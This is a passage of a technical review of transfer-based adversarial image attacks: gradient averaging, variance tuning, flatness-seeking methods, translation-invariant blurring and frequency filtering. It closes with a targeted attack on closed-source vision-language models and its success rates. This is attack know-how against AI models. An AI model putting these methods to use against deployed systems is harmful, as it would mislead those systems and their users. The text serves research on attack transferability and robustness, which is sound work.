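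Wu and colleagues also tested how well the images withstood rotation, blurring, compression and added noise. After these changes, the averaged attack's images still fooled the victim model more often than images from ordinary attacks did. The attack optimizes only for resistance to Gaussian noise, so the resistance to the other changes was a side effect.

### Noise width and bias

Wu and colleagues found that attack success kept rising with the number of noisy copies, but peaked at a noise width of about 15, on the scale from 0 to 255, for one surrogate and about 20 for another. If the noise is too narrow, local fluctuations in the gradient remain after averaging, and if it is too wide, the average is biased because it includes gradients from images too far from the current one.

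Suppose the loss also contains a broad wave with $k = 0.1$ that both models share. By the ripple formula, noise of width 1 preserves 99.5% of this wave, but noise of width 30 multiplies it by 0.011, damping it as much as width 1 damped the fine ripple. Smoothing damps features according to their scale, regardless of whether they are specific to the surrogate or shared by both models.

A width of 15 is also fairly large. In a 224 by 224 colour picture, the noise has a typical length of about 5,800, the same as a change that moves every pixel value by the full budget of 15. The noisy copies are about as far from the current image as the finished adversarial image can be from the original. The fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues plotted occur over far shorter distances, so the attack smooths out much more than imperceptible fluctuations. This broader smoothing favours images surrounded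 by others with high loss, often called flat maxima, which may partly explain the attack's success.

Averaging did almost nothing for one surrogate, LeNet, an older and simpler network. Wu and colleagues compared one-step attacks on small CIFAR-10 images with and without averaging gradients over 100 nearby copies of each image. Averaging raised the success rate from 71.6% to 90.0% for attacks transferred from a ResNet to a DenseNet, but the rate went from 29.0% to 28.7% for attacks transferred from LeNet to the same ResNet. LeNet classified only 76.9% of test images correctly, against more than 92% for the other two networks, and Wu and colleagues suggest that its decision boundaries differ too much from theirs. If so, the error is mostly bias, which averaging cannot reduce. LeNet is also shallow, so its gradients may have contained little noise even without averaging, and the experiment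 does not separate the two explanations.

*Season* (2026), a paper on another transfer attack, objects that methods of this kind are still limited by the surrogate's own bias. For example, convolutional networks rely on texture, so they are biased surrogates for vision transformers, which rely more on shape. This limit is real, but averaging can still help because a surrogate can be noisy as well as biased. The gain in transfer from the VGG network to the DenseNet shows that it can help a great deal even when the surrogate is a poor match for the victim.

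### Variance tuning

Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, keep the gradient at the current image and add a correction to it. They call the correction the "gradient variance" and define it as

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x J(x + r_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

where each entry of $r_i$ is drawn uniformly from a range around zero. Despite its name, $V$ is not a variance in the statistical sense but a vector, the mean gradient of the neighbours minus the image's own gradient. If the neighbours average +2 at a pixel and the image's own gradient there is −3, then $V$ is +5 at that pixel.

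Adding $V(x_t)$ to the gradient at $x_t$ would cancel the image's own gradient and leave the plain average over neighbours. The 2026 review by Wang, Ge and colleagues writes the method in this form. The original algorithm instead carries the correction over from the previous step:

$$\tilde g_t = \nabla_x J(x_t, y) + V(x_{t-1})$$

This has the form of a control variate, a standard way to reduce the noise in an estimate. The method uses a second quantity whose average is known and whose error resembles the error in the estimate, and subtracts that error from the estimate. Here the second quantity is the gradient at the previous image, and its average is taken over neighbouring images. Wang and He were inspired by methods that do this in network training, including stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG). They point out that their method averages over nearby images rather than training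 examples, and aims at transfer rather than faster convergence.

A control variate works only if the two errors are similar. Let $d_t$ be the ordinary gradient at $x_t$ minus the smoothed gradient there. With enough neighbours, $V(x_{t-1})$ is close to $-d_{t-1}$, so the tuned gradient is approximately the smoothed gradient plus $d_t - d_{t-1}$. If both errors have the same variance and their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of this difference is $2(1-\rho)$ times that of $d_t$. The correction therefore adds noise whenever $\rho$ is below 0.5. SVRG avoids this problem by using the same training example in both gradients. Variance tuning relies on successive images having similar gradients, which they may not have where gradients are shattered.

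Momentum largely fixes this problem. VMI-FGSM, the main version of variance tuning, updates the image using a running sum of all the tuned gradients so far. Each error enters this sum with a plus sign and, one step later, with a minus sign, so only the latest error remains. The table shows this for one pixel whose smoothed gradient is +2 throughout.

| Step | Own gradient | Correction carried over | Tuned gradient | Sum of own gradients | Sum of tuned gradients |
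|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | +5 | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| 3 | −2 | +2 | 0 | −5 | +2 |

Ordinary momentum moves the pixel the wrong way at all three steps, while variance tuning does so only at the first. The cancellation is only approximate in the actual attack because the algorithm rescales each tuned gradient before adding it and estimates the average from a limited number of neighbours.

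Wang and He tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the victim, variance tuning raised the success rate of a momentum attack from 43.6% to 71.7%. Against a victim trained partly on adversarial examples, the rate rose from 13.1% to 32.8%. Each step used 20 neighbours plus the image itself, so the tuned attack computed 210 gradients per image, compared with ten for the momentum attack.

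The neighbours' pixel values differed from the current image's by up to 24. This gives a standard deviation of about 14, close to the best width Wu and colleagues found. This range worked best against ordinary victims, but success against adversarially trained victims was still rising at wider ranges. The best width thus depends on the victim as well as the surrogate, and a black-box attacker cannot measure it directly. Results improved only slowly with more than 20 neighbours.

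### Sampling along the previous gradient

Random neighbours lie in every direction from the current image. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, place them on a single line instead. Their attack, EMI-FGSM, averages the gradients at

$$x_t + c_i\,\bar g_{t-1}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

where $\bar g_{t-1}$ is the average gradient from the previous step and the numbers $c_i$ are evenly spaced from −7 to 7. With 11 points, the middle one is the current image, five lie ahead in the direction of the last gradient and five lie behind. The attack adds the average to its momentum. It smooths the loss only along the direction in which the last average gradient pointed.

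This requires 11 gradients per step, about half as many as variance tuning. Its attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 on 72.7% of images, about the same as variance tuning's 71.7% in a separate but similar test. Against the adversarially trained victim mentioned above, they succeeded on only 20.3%, compared with 32.8% for variance tuning.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also tried random neighbours within their own method. These did considerably worse than points on the line against ordinary victims and slightly better against adversarially trained ones. However, the random neighbours differed from the current image by at most 1.6 per pixel value, compared with 24 in variance tuning. The neighbourhood's width strongly affects random sampling, so this comparison does not show that a line is better than a well-chosen neighbourhood. A second variant placed the points along the accumulated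 momentum and also did worse, which the researchers attribute to the momentum containing too much information from earlier steps.

In *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) sample neighbours in a chain, drawing each one around the one before. A neighbour's typical distance from the current image grows with the square root of the number of links between them, so one average covers both narrow and wide neighbourhoods. A chain of $N$ links requires $N + 1$ gradients per step.

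### Weighting neighbours and responding to sign changes

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, object to the delay in variance tuning, because a correction from the previous image may not suit the current one. Their gradient relevance attack (GRA) samples neighbours of the current image and lets their agreement with the image's own gradient decide how much to rely on them. If $G$ is the image's own gradient, $\bar G$ the neighbours' average and $s$ the cosine similarity between the two, the attack uses

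$$s\,G + (1-s)\,\bar G$$

The image's own gradient gets most of the weight when it agrees closely with the neighbours' average. If they differ, the average gets most of the weight because it is computed from 20 images instead of one.

When gradients are very noisy, this rule is close to plain averaging. Suppose $r$, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one gradient, is 0.02, as in the earlier example with crops. The cosine between one gradient and the average of 20 independent ones is then about 0.07, so the neighbours get 93% of the weight. A second version of GRA computes a separate weight for each neighbour. It did slightly worse, with an average success rate of 71.7% against 72.6% when Inception-v3 was the surrogate.

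The other part of GRA concerns pixels that keep reversing direction. Zhu and colleagues found that in five existing attacks with a budget of 16, pixels ended on average only 10 to 11 away from their starting values. In the two attacks they examined further, more than 95% of pixels were still changing at every step, many of them back and forth. With a fixed step size, such a pixel can repeatedly overshoot the best value.

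GRA therefore gives each pixel value its own step size and multiplies it by 0.94 whenever the sign of its momentum changes. After five reversals, a step of 1.6 has shrunk to about 1.17. A reversal may mean that the pixel is near its best value, as Zhu and colleagues suppose, or that its gradient is mostly noise. A smaller step makes sense either way. The choice of factor had a modest effect on transfer, with values between 0.5 and 1 (no shrinking) changing average success by about five percentage points at most.

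GRA and variance tuning both compute 21 gradients per step, but GRA's success rate from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 was 87.1%, compared with 71.7% for variance tuning. With only five neighbours, GRA still reached 78.1%. It samples from a much wider neighbourhood, where each pixel value can change by up to 56, and Zhu and colleagues credit the weighting with making this width usable. They did not test plain averaging over the same neighbourhood, so the weighting's own contribution is unknown.

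The table gives the cost of each method at the settings in its main experiments.

| Method | Nearby images | Gradients per step | Steps | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-reduced attack | Gaussian noise, width 15 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Variance tuning | Random, up to 24 per pixel value, around the previous image | 21 | 10 | 210 |
| Enhanced momentum | 11 points along the previous average gradient | 11 | 10 | 110 |
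| Gradient relevance attack | Random, up to 56 per pixel value | 21 | 10 | 210 |

In their main tests, Wu and colleagues compared the variance-reduced attack with an ordinary attack that used the same number of gradients, and Zhu and colleagues compared GRA with variance tuning, both of which use 210 gradients. The papers on variance tuning and enhanced momentum instead compared their methods with momentum attacks that computed ten gradients per image. Extra computation alone probably does not explain the gains of these two methods, since raising the ordinary attack from five gradients to 100 added only 3.5 to 8.2 percentage points in the two pairs that Wu and colleagues tested with both numbers of gradients.

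## Whether flat loss surfaces explain transfer

Besides reducing noise, averaging gradients over nearby images changes where the attack ends up. Several papers suggest that this second effect is what makes the altered images transfer. The argument has three steps:

1. Local averaging favours flat maxima, which are images whose neighbours also have a high loss.
2. The loss at a flat maximum depends less on the details of one model.
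3. Images at flat maxima therefore transfer better.

The first step follows almost directly from the definition of the smoothed loss. For the second step, *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) compares a surrogate with a copy whose weights differ slightly. An image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may miss the corresponding peak of the copy's loss, while for an image on a broad peak the copy's loss stays nearly as high.

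This reasoning holds exactly if the victim's loss is the surrogate's loss shifted by some distance in input space. If the surrogate's loss stays above 8 everywhere within that distance of the image, the victim's loss at the image is also above 8. Real victims differ from the surrogate in other ways as well, and their loss may have no peak near the image.

### Three definitions of flatness

Papers measure flatness in at least three ways. For a neighbourhood of radius $\rho$ around the image $x$, they are:

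- the worst-case drop, $J(x) - \min_{\|u\|\le\rho} J(x+u)$
- the average drop, $J(x) - E[J(x+u)]$, with $u$ drawn at random from the neighbourhood
- the largest gradient, $\max_{\|u\|\le\rho}\|\nabla J(x+u)\|$

A smaller value means a flatter surface. Some papers reverse the sign of the loss and use the term "flat minima" for the same thing.

These definitions can disagree even with a single input. For example, suppose three loss curves all equal 10 at $x = 0$, and the neighbourhood runs from −1 to 1. The first is a hill, $10 - 2|x|$. The second is a fine ripple, $9.5 + 0.5\cos(40x)$. The third is a plateau at 10 with one V-shaped notch between 0.5 and 0.6, where the loss falls to 4.

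| Curve | Worst-case drop | Average drop | Largest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ripple | 1 | 0.49 | 20 |
| Plateau with notch | 6 | 0.15 | 120 |

The ripple is flattest when measured by worst-case drop, the plateau by average drop, and the hill by largest gradient. The largest gradient is the strictest measure, because the worst-case drop is at most $\rho$ times the largest gradient and the average drop is at most the worst-case drop. A small average drop does not guarantee that either of the other two is small.

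None of these measures accounts for how high the loss is. An unaltered photograph may lie in a very flat region where the model labels every neighbouring image correctly. An attack therefore has to find a flat region while keeping the loss high, which *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes as a significant challenge.

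### Attacks that seek flat regions

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), the method of Qin and colleagues, maximizes the lowest loss nearby:

$$\max_{x^{adv}}\ \min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\rho} J(x^{adv}+n,\,y)$$

At each step, the attacker searches for the nearby change $n$ that weakens the attack most, using several small gradient-sign steps that lower the loss. The attacker then updates the current image using the gradient computed at the image changed by $n$. A late-start variant skips this search during the first 100 steps, when the attack is still weak even on the surrogate.

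With a budget of 16 and 400 steps, RAP raised the average untargeted success rate by 9.6 percentage points over I-FGSM and by 16.3 points over a momentum attack. It updates the image with one gradient instead of an average, so lower variance within a step cannot explain the gain. However, its search computed six to eight extra gradients per step in these tests, which the baselines did not. The benefit also depends on the surrogate. RAP raised the success rate of I-FGSM from 34.6% to 57.0% for attacks from a ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, but with a 16-layer VGG network as the surrogate, it changed the rate by less than three points on every victim.

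Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, use the largest nearby gradient. They assume that if two altered copies of a photograph differ in this measure, the one with the smaller value tends to transfer better. Finding the largest gradient is impractical, so their attack, PGN (penalizing gradient norm), draws a random neighbour $x'$ and maximizes

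$$J(x', y) - \lambda\,\|\nabla J(x', y)\|$$

Following the gradient of the penalty exactly would require second derivatives. PGN approximates them from two ordinary gradients. Let $g(x')$ be the gradient at $x'$ and $v$ the unit vector in the opposite direction. The penalty contributes $\lambda$ times the rate at which the gradient changes along $v$, which is roughly $[g(x'+\alpha v) - g(x')]/\alpha$ for a small step $\alpha$. Writing $\delta$ for $\lambda/\alpha$, the whole update direction is

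$$(1-\delta)\,g(x') + \delta\,g(x'+\alpha v)$$

The best value of $\delta$ was 0.5, which makes this a plain average of the gradient at the neighbour and the gradient slightly downhill from it. The full attack repeats this for 20 neighbours, so it follows the mean of 40 nearby gradients. Penalizing the gradient norm is therefore very close in practice to the local averaging described in the previous section.

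PGN's attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 on 90.6% of images, compared with 84.5% for RAP and 74.8% for variance tuning. Adding PGN's penalty alone to I-FGSM raised its success rate on Inception-v4 from 27.8% to 37.9%, or to 39.2% with exact second derivatives. Most of the increase from 27.8% to 90.6% comes from combining the penalty with momentum and many neighbours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical analysis linking flatness to transfer.

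Maximin expected flatness (MEF) combines the worst case with the average. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as neighborhood conditional sampling. The attack searches for images whose neighbours' losses have a high mean and a small standard deviation. It shifts each random neighbour slightly in a direction that should weaken the attack, then averages the gradients at the shifted points. It estimates the shifts from gradients computed in earlier steps, so they require no extra gradient calculations.

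MEF needs half as many gradients as PGN, and its attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to a ResNet-101 on 86.2% of images, compared with 81.2% for PGN. On Inception-v4 the two were nearly level, at 91.2% and 90.6%. The penalty on the standard deviation probably contributes little, because its weight at the published settings is about 0.0006, which changes each neighbour's share of the average by less than 1%. The average loss and the shifted neighbours must account for most of the improvement.

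Comparisons among these attacks also depend heavily on how researchers run the baselines. Ge and colleagues found that RAP misled an adversarially trained network on 56.9% of images, while Qiu and colleagues found 16.3% for the same network. Both used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and 400 steps. This gap is larger than most of the improvements over RAP that either paper reports.

### A bound on transfer, term by term

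*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) supplies some of the missing theory. Zheng, Wu and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on RAP, adapt a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. In their version, the altered image replaces the trained model, the surrogates replace the training data, and the victims replace the new data.

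Their risk, $R$, is the attacker's average loss over a set of models, so it is low when the attack succeeds. With high probability over the choice of surrogates,

$$R_V(x) \le R_S(x) + \Big[\max_{\|u\|\le\rho} R_S(x+u) - R_S(x)\Big] + \frac{D}{c_1} + c_2 r + \varepsilon_{PAC}$$

The left side is the risk over the victims the attacker might face. The terms on the right are:

- $R_S(x)$, the average risk on the $K$ surrogates in use.
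- The bracket, which is the worst-case drop from the earlier list with the sign of the loss reversed.
- $D$, the adversarial model discrepancy. It measures how differently victims and surrogates respond to altered images, counting only those images whose average risk over the surrogate distribution is at most $r$. In its simplest version, $D$ is the largest gap between the average loss on victims and on surrogates for any such image.
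- $c_2 r$, an allowance that depends on the same cut-off $r$. In some versions of the bound, a larger $c_1$ reduces the weight on $D$ but requires a larger $c_2$. The simplest version has no such term.
- $\varepsilon_{PAC}$, the sampling error from using only $K$ surrogates to represent the distribution they came from.

Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, $c_1$ is 1 and the last two terms are negligible. One image has a surrogate risk of 0.05 and a worst-case drop of 0.45. A flatter image has 0.10 for both. If the discrepancy $D$ is 0.1, flattening lowers the bound from 0.6 to 0.3. If $D$ is 0.8, flattening lowers it from 1.3 to 1.0, which guarantees nothing because the risk cannot exceed 1. For a given $r$, the discrepancy depends on the models, not on the chosen image, so flattening cannot reduce it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that low sharpness alone cannot guarantee transfer, and that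 attackers also need diverse surrogates to control the discrepancy.

The bound is more useful as a guide to what matters than as a numerical guarantee. The sampling error is

$$\varepsilon_{PAC} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{d}{2}\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\epsilon^2}{\rho^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log K}{d}}\big)^2\Big) + \log\frac{K}{\eta} + \tilde O(1)}{2(K-1)}}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values, $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, $\eta$ is the allowed chance that the bound fails and $\tilde O(1)$ stands for smaller terms. With one surrogate the denominator is zero, so the bound offers no guarantee for the single-surrogate tests of RAP, PGN and MEF described above. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with $\rho$ equal to $\epsilon$, even 1,000 surrogates leave an error above 5, on a loss that runs from 0 to 1. Widening the neighbourhood reduces this error but can increase the worst-case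 drop. Nor can the attacker compute $D$, because the victims are unknown.

### The case against flatness

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, had already argued that a flat adversarial example need not transfer better. They bound the expected squared difference between the victim's loss and the surrogate's loss at the altered image. Their bound adds three components:

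- how much the two models' losses and gradients differ on the original image
- the squared gradient norm at the altered image
- the curvature there, which is how quickly the gradient changes

The last two components also grow with the size of the alteration. Fan and colleagues measure flatness by the gradient component. An image can have a small gradient but a large curvature, so they conclude that flatness does not determine the bound.

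They illustrate this with the curve $\sin(x^2)$. At $x = 0$ the gradient is zero and the curvature is 2. At about $x = 0.81$ the curvature is zero and the gradient is 1.28. The sum of gradient and curvature is smaller at the second point, even though the gradient there is larger.

The gradient at one point is a poor measure of flatness because a smooth peak has a zero gradient at its top whether it is broad or narrow. For example, the first peak of $\sin(x^2)$, at about $x = 1.25$, has a zero gradient but a curvature of magnitude 6.3. This objection is much weaker against the worst-case drop or the largest gradient nearby, since both increase when a peak becomes narrower.

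Fan and colleagues' own attack, TPA, is designed to find a stronger form of flatness. It penalizes the average gradient norm over a neighbourhood, because gradients that are small throughout a region cannot change much within it. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, TPA misled a vision transformer on 93.5% of images, compared with 62.6% for RAP. Fan and colleagues distinguish TPA from earlier methods, including PGN, by saying that those methods penalize the gradient only at the altered image. But PGN also penalizes the gradient at random neighbours, so the two attacks are more similar than this distinction suggests.

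The theorem also assumes that the squared length of the alteration is small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an alteration that changes every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by the full budget of 16/255 has a squared length of about 590.

Zheng and colleagues agree that flatness is insufficient, but they list TPA alongside RAP, PGN and MEF as an attack that ignores the gap between surrogate and victim. Fan and colleagues had set this gap aside because it is constant for any given pair of models. They expect it to be modest in practice, because two models that both classify the original images well should have similar losses and gradients.

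The evidence favours Zheng's group. The ImageNet models that Liu and colleagues compared had nearly perpendicular gradients, and the images that Wu and colleagues computed on one VGG network misled another VGG network far more often than they misled a DenseNet. Flatness on the surrogate cannot explain that difference, because it was the same for both victims. In 2021, Yang and colleagues derived a lower bound on transfer that depends on both how smooth the models are and how similar their gradients are, according to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025).

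### Flatness in the surrogate's weights

All these measures describe how the loss changes with the image while the model stays fixed. A surrogate also has a training loss, which changes with its weights. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) studied the flatness of this training-loss surface to explain why surrogates often work better if their training stops early.

Gubri and colleagues found evidence against the usual explanation for why stopping a surrogate's training early improves transfer. According to that explanation, networks first learn robust features, which small changes to an image cannot disrupt, and later learn brittle ones. The researchers trained one surrogate on images altered to contain mostly robust features and another on images with mostly brittle features. Stopping early helped both to a similar degree, but if the explanation were right, longer training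 should have helped the second.

The researchers found that transfer was more closely connected with the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the data, cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its value after 50 passes and again after 100. For each of ten victims, transfer was best between passes 51 and 55. When they moved the cut, the peak moved with it, and a constant learning rate produced no peak. The training loss abruptly became flatter in the weights after each cut. As training continued, it slowly became sharper and transfer declined.

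This timing shows only a correlation, because cutting the learning rate changes much else about a network. A more direct test used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low even at the worst nearby setting of the weights. RAP applies the same idea to the image. The table gives average success rates over ten victims with a budget of 4. SAM was run with an unusually wide neighbourhood.

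| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, full length | 17.8% | 56.1% |
| Standard, stopped early | 20.0% | 70.2% |
| SAM | 48.8% | 85.5% |

Better classification does not explain the gain in transfer, since this form of SAM reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 67.9% in a separate test with a smaller ImageNet network. Stronger weight decay, another common way to constrain a network during training, did not improve transfer. SAM may change more than flatness, but the gain is stronger evidence for the role of flatness than the timing of the peaks is.

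Flatness in the weights and flatness around the image also appear to help separately. On ImageNet with the same budget, RAP reached 26.2% with the standard surrogate and 56.2% with the SAM surrogate. Compared with the rates in the table, RAP added about eight points for each surrogate, while switching to the SAM surrogate added about 30. Gubri and colleagues interpret these gains as distinct effects, with SAM giving the surrogate more generic features and RAP keeping the image from fitting one surrogate too closely. More generic features would change the surrogate's mean gradient, so the larger gain may come from less bias rather than less noise.

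## Averaging over shifts and crops, and filtering the gradient

The averaging methods described so far leave the picture in place and change its pixel values slightly. An attacker can also shift the picture by a few pixels or crop it, and average the gradients over the resulting copies. For shifts, the attacker can take a shortcut and blur one gradient instead of computing the whole average. The argument behind this shortcut fails for vision transformers, so recent attacks on vision-language models compute the gradients of several crops instead.

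### From shifted images to a blurred gradient

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted attacks that transfer to defended classifiers. Some of these classifiers train on adversarial examples, and others clean up or randomly resize an image before labelling it. Maps of the image regions that matter most to each classifier looked similar for ordinary classifiers but different for defended ones. The researchers concluded that an attack computed on an ordinary surrogate, with the image in one exact position, fits that surrogate's regions too closely. Their translation-invariant attack therefore maximizes a weighted sum of losses over shifted copies:

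$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,J(T_{ij}(x), y)$$

Here $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels along one axis and $j$ along the other, where $i$ and $j$ range from $-k$ to $k$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of that shift. With $k = 7$ there are 225 shifted copies, so each step would require 225 gradients.

The shortcut takes two steps. Write $g(x)$ for the gradient of the loss at image $x$. A pixel of $x$ appears at a different position in the shifted copy, so the attacker computes the gradient at the copy and then shifts it back:

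$$\nabla_x J(T_{ij}(x), y) = T_{-i,-j}\big(g(T_{ij}(x))\big)$$

This is exact, apart from effects at the image's borders. The next step is an assumption: for small shifts, the gradient at the shifted copy is roughly the same, pixel for pixel, as the gradient at the original. Replacing $g(T_{ij}(x))$ with $g(x)$ gives

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\big(g(x)\big) = W * g(x)$$

where $W$ is a grid of the weights, called a kernel, and the star stands for convolution, which replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted average of the entries around it. One gradient and a blur now do the work of 225 gradients.

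The assumption is that the gradient stays in place while the image moves. Suppose the gradient along a row of five pixels is (0, 0, 6, 0, 0), and the attacker averages over shifts of −1, 0 and +1 with equal weights. If the gradient stays in place, undoing the shifts gives copies at three positions, which average to (0, 2, 2, 2, 0). If the gradient moves with the image, undoing the shifts gives (0, 0, 6, 0, 0) every time, so the average is the original gradient, without blur.

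Dong and colleagues justify the assumption by the translation invariance of convolutional networks, which can recognize an object wherever it appears. They checked on four classifiers that the average loss varies smoothly under shifts of up to ten pixels. But if invariance were perfect, so that $J(T_{ij}(x), y)$ equalled $J(x, y)$ for every image, the sum over shifted copies would be the original loss, and summing would leave the gradient unchanged. A steady loss under shifts is therefore poor evidence for the blur, which must work for some other reason if it works at all.

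One possible reason blurring the gradient helps is that it averages the gradients of neighbouring pixels. If those pixels have the same mean gradient and independent noise, a uniform average over 15 by 15 pixels divides the noise's standard deviation by 15, without computing any additional gradients. But if the mean gradient changes sign from one pixel to the next, the blur also cancels the signal and adds bias.

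Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, extended the shortcut to rotation and scaling. They convert the gradient to polar coordinates, where a rotation is a shift in angle and a slight change of scale is roughly a shift in radius, and then blur the result. They report a 35.5% improvement in success rate over an attack that samples transformed copies, with about 99% less computation.

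Xiang and colleagues also note that the approximation requires the gradient to change smoothly from one image to another and the transformed images to be close to the original. Shattered gradients violate the first requirement. Even a small shift may violate the second, because moving a photograph by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by 100 or more, far beyond the usual perturbation budget of 16.

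### What the blur gains against defended classifiers

Dong and colleagues tested the blur on 1,000 images and eight defences, with a budget of 16. The table gives success rates averaged over the defences.

| Attack | Surrogates | Without blur | With blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | Inception-v3 | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| Momentum, ten steps | Inception-v3 | 14.5% | 29.5% |
| Momentum with random resizing | Inception-v3 | 19.7% | 41.1% |
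| Momentum with random resizing | Four classifiers | 61.9% | 82.0% |

Each row compares two attacks that differ only in the blur and compute the same number of gradients, so extra computation cannot explain the gain. Kernels that give distant pixels less weight did better than uniform ones. Success rose with kernel size up to about 15 by 15 pixels and then levelled off.

The gain varied across defences. For the strongest attack, computed on four surrogates, the blur raised the success rate from 57.7% to 82.6% against a defence that uses a trained network to remove adversarial noise. Against JPEG compression, it raised the rate only from 82.5% to 83.4%.

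For victims without defences, the researchers used a smaller kernel of 7 by 7 pixels and found improvements in most cases. They also cite earlier work in which the gradients of defended networks follow shapes that people recognize, while those of ordinary networks look very noisy. If this is generally true, blurring the surrogate's gradient may make it more like a defended victim's, which would reduce bias as well as noise and explain why a wide kernel suits defended victims.

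### The 2018 competition

A few months earlier, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) had used the same blur in a competition entry, without deriving it from shifts. *CAAD 2018* describes their entries to the contest, in which attack programs tried to fool other teams' defences. The budget was 32, and programs had about one second per image, which allowed at most ten steps on the team's group of surrogates.

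Targeted attacks had barely transferred in the previous year's contest, and that year's winning attack still failed at the new budget. The team tried smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian filter, hoping to find changes less specific to the surrogate models. The table gives targeted success rates after ten steps on 1,000 images.

| Attack | NASNet, no defence | Denoising defence | Random resizing defence |
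|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| Momentum with random resizing | 0.86% | 0.05% | 17.6% |
| Momentum with blur | 29.6% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
| Momentum with both | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

NASNet is the clearest test of transfer because it was not one of the surrogates. The random resizing defence is a less clear test because it used one of the surrogates, and the attack with random resizing copied its preprocessing. On NASNet, the blur alone raised the success rate from nearly zero to about 30%. It reduced success on the surrogates only slightly, from 87.4% to 82.4% on the strongest adversarially trained network.

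The team won first place for both targeted and untargeted attacks, and its targeted entry combined the blur with random resizing. Sharma and colleagues wrote that "the unreasonable effectiveness of gradient smoothing is not well-understood". Without the blur, the momentum attack still reached only 0.52% on NASNet after 1,000 steps, so it failed because its direction was wrong for this victim, not because it took too few steps.

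### Filtering by frequency

A blur is a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual variation and weakens rapid variation. Frequency here means how quickly the gradient's values alternate from pixel to pixel. It is unrelated to the ripples in the earlier Gaussian smoothing example, which described how the loss changes as a pixel's value changes.

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, filter frequencies directly. Their targeted attack on vision-language models, FRA-Attack, processes each gradient in four steps:

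1. A discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites the gradient as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern has a vertical frequency $u$, a horizontal frequency $v$ and a coefficient that gives its strength.
2. For a picture of height $H$ and width $W$, each pattern gets a relative frequency $d = \sqrt{u^2+v^2}\,/\sqrt{H^2+W^2}$. This is 0 for a constant pattern and close to 1 for the finest checkerboard.
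3. The filter multiplies each coefficient by $(1-d)^p$, with $p = 1.5$ by default.
4. The inverse transform turns the result back into a gradient, which then enters a momentum update.

The filter keeps all of a constant pattern, 35% of a pattern at $d = 0.5$, and almost none of the finest checkerboard. It blurs much less than the translation-invariant attack does. The filter keeps 65% of a pattern that repeats every eight pixels in both directions, while a uniform 15 by 15 average would keep about 0.4%.

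When FRA-Attack compares the features of the adversarial and target images, it keeps high frequencies and discards low ones. This is consistent with its gradient filter, which acts on the gradient at individual pixels, because the frequencies in the comparison describe how feature vectors vary from one image patch to the next.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the part of the gradient specific to the surrogate lies mostly in its high frequencies. They cite a paper on prompt learning for vision-language models as evidence, but do not compare the gradients of different models frequency by frequency, which would test the claim directly. They also call the filter "model-agnostic" because its formula uses only the frequency and no statistics from the surrogate. This is true of the formula, but it does not show that what remains after filtering is common to all models.

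The ablation, which removes one component at a time, gives mixed support for the filter. On 1,000 image pairs, removing the filter lowered success from 44.5% to 39.0% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 72.7% on Claude Opus 4.6. On Gemini 3 Flash, removing it raised success from 50.8% to 53.1%, although the paper's text describes the filter as a marginal gain on that model. The researchers report that results vary by two to three percentage points between random seeds, so the Gemini result may be chance.

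They also varied the filter's strength, using 100 image pairs and six victims.

| Exponent $p$ | Share kept at $d = 0.5$ | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 62.8% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 60.5% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 65.0% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 69.0% |
| 2.0 | 25% | 63.0% |
| 2.5 | 18% | 57.0% |
| 3.0 | 13% | 53.5% |

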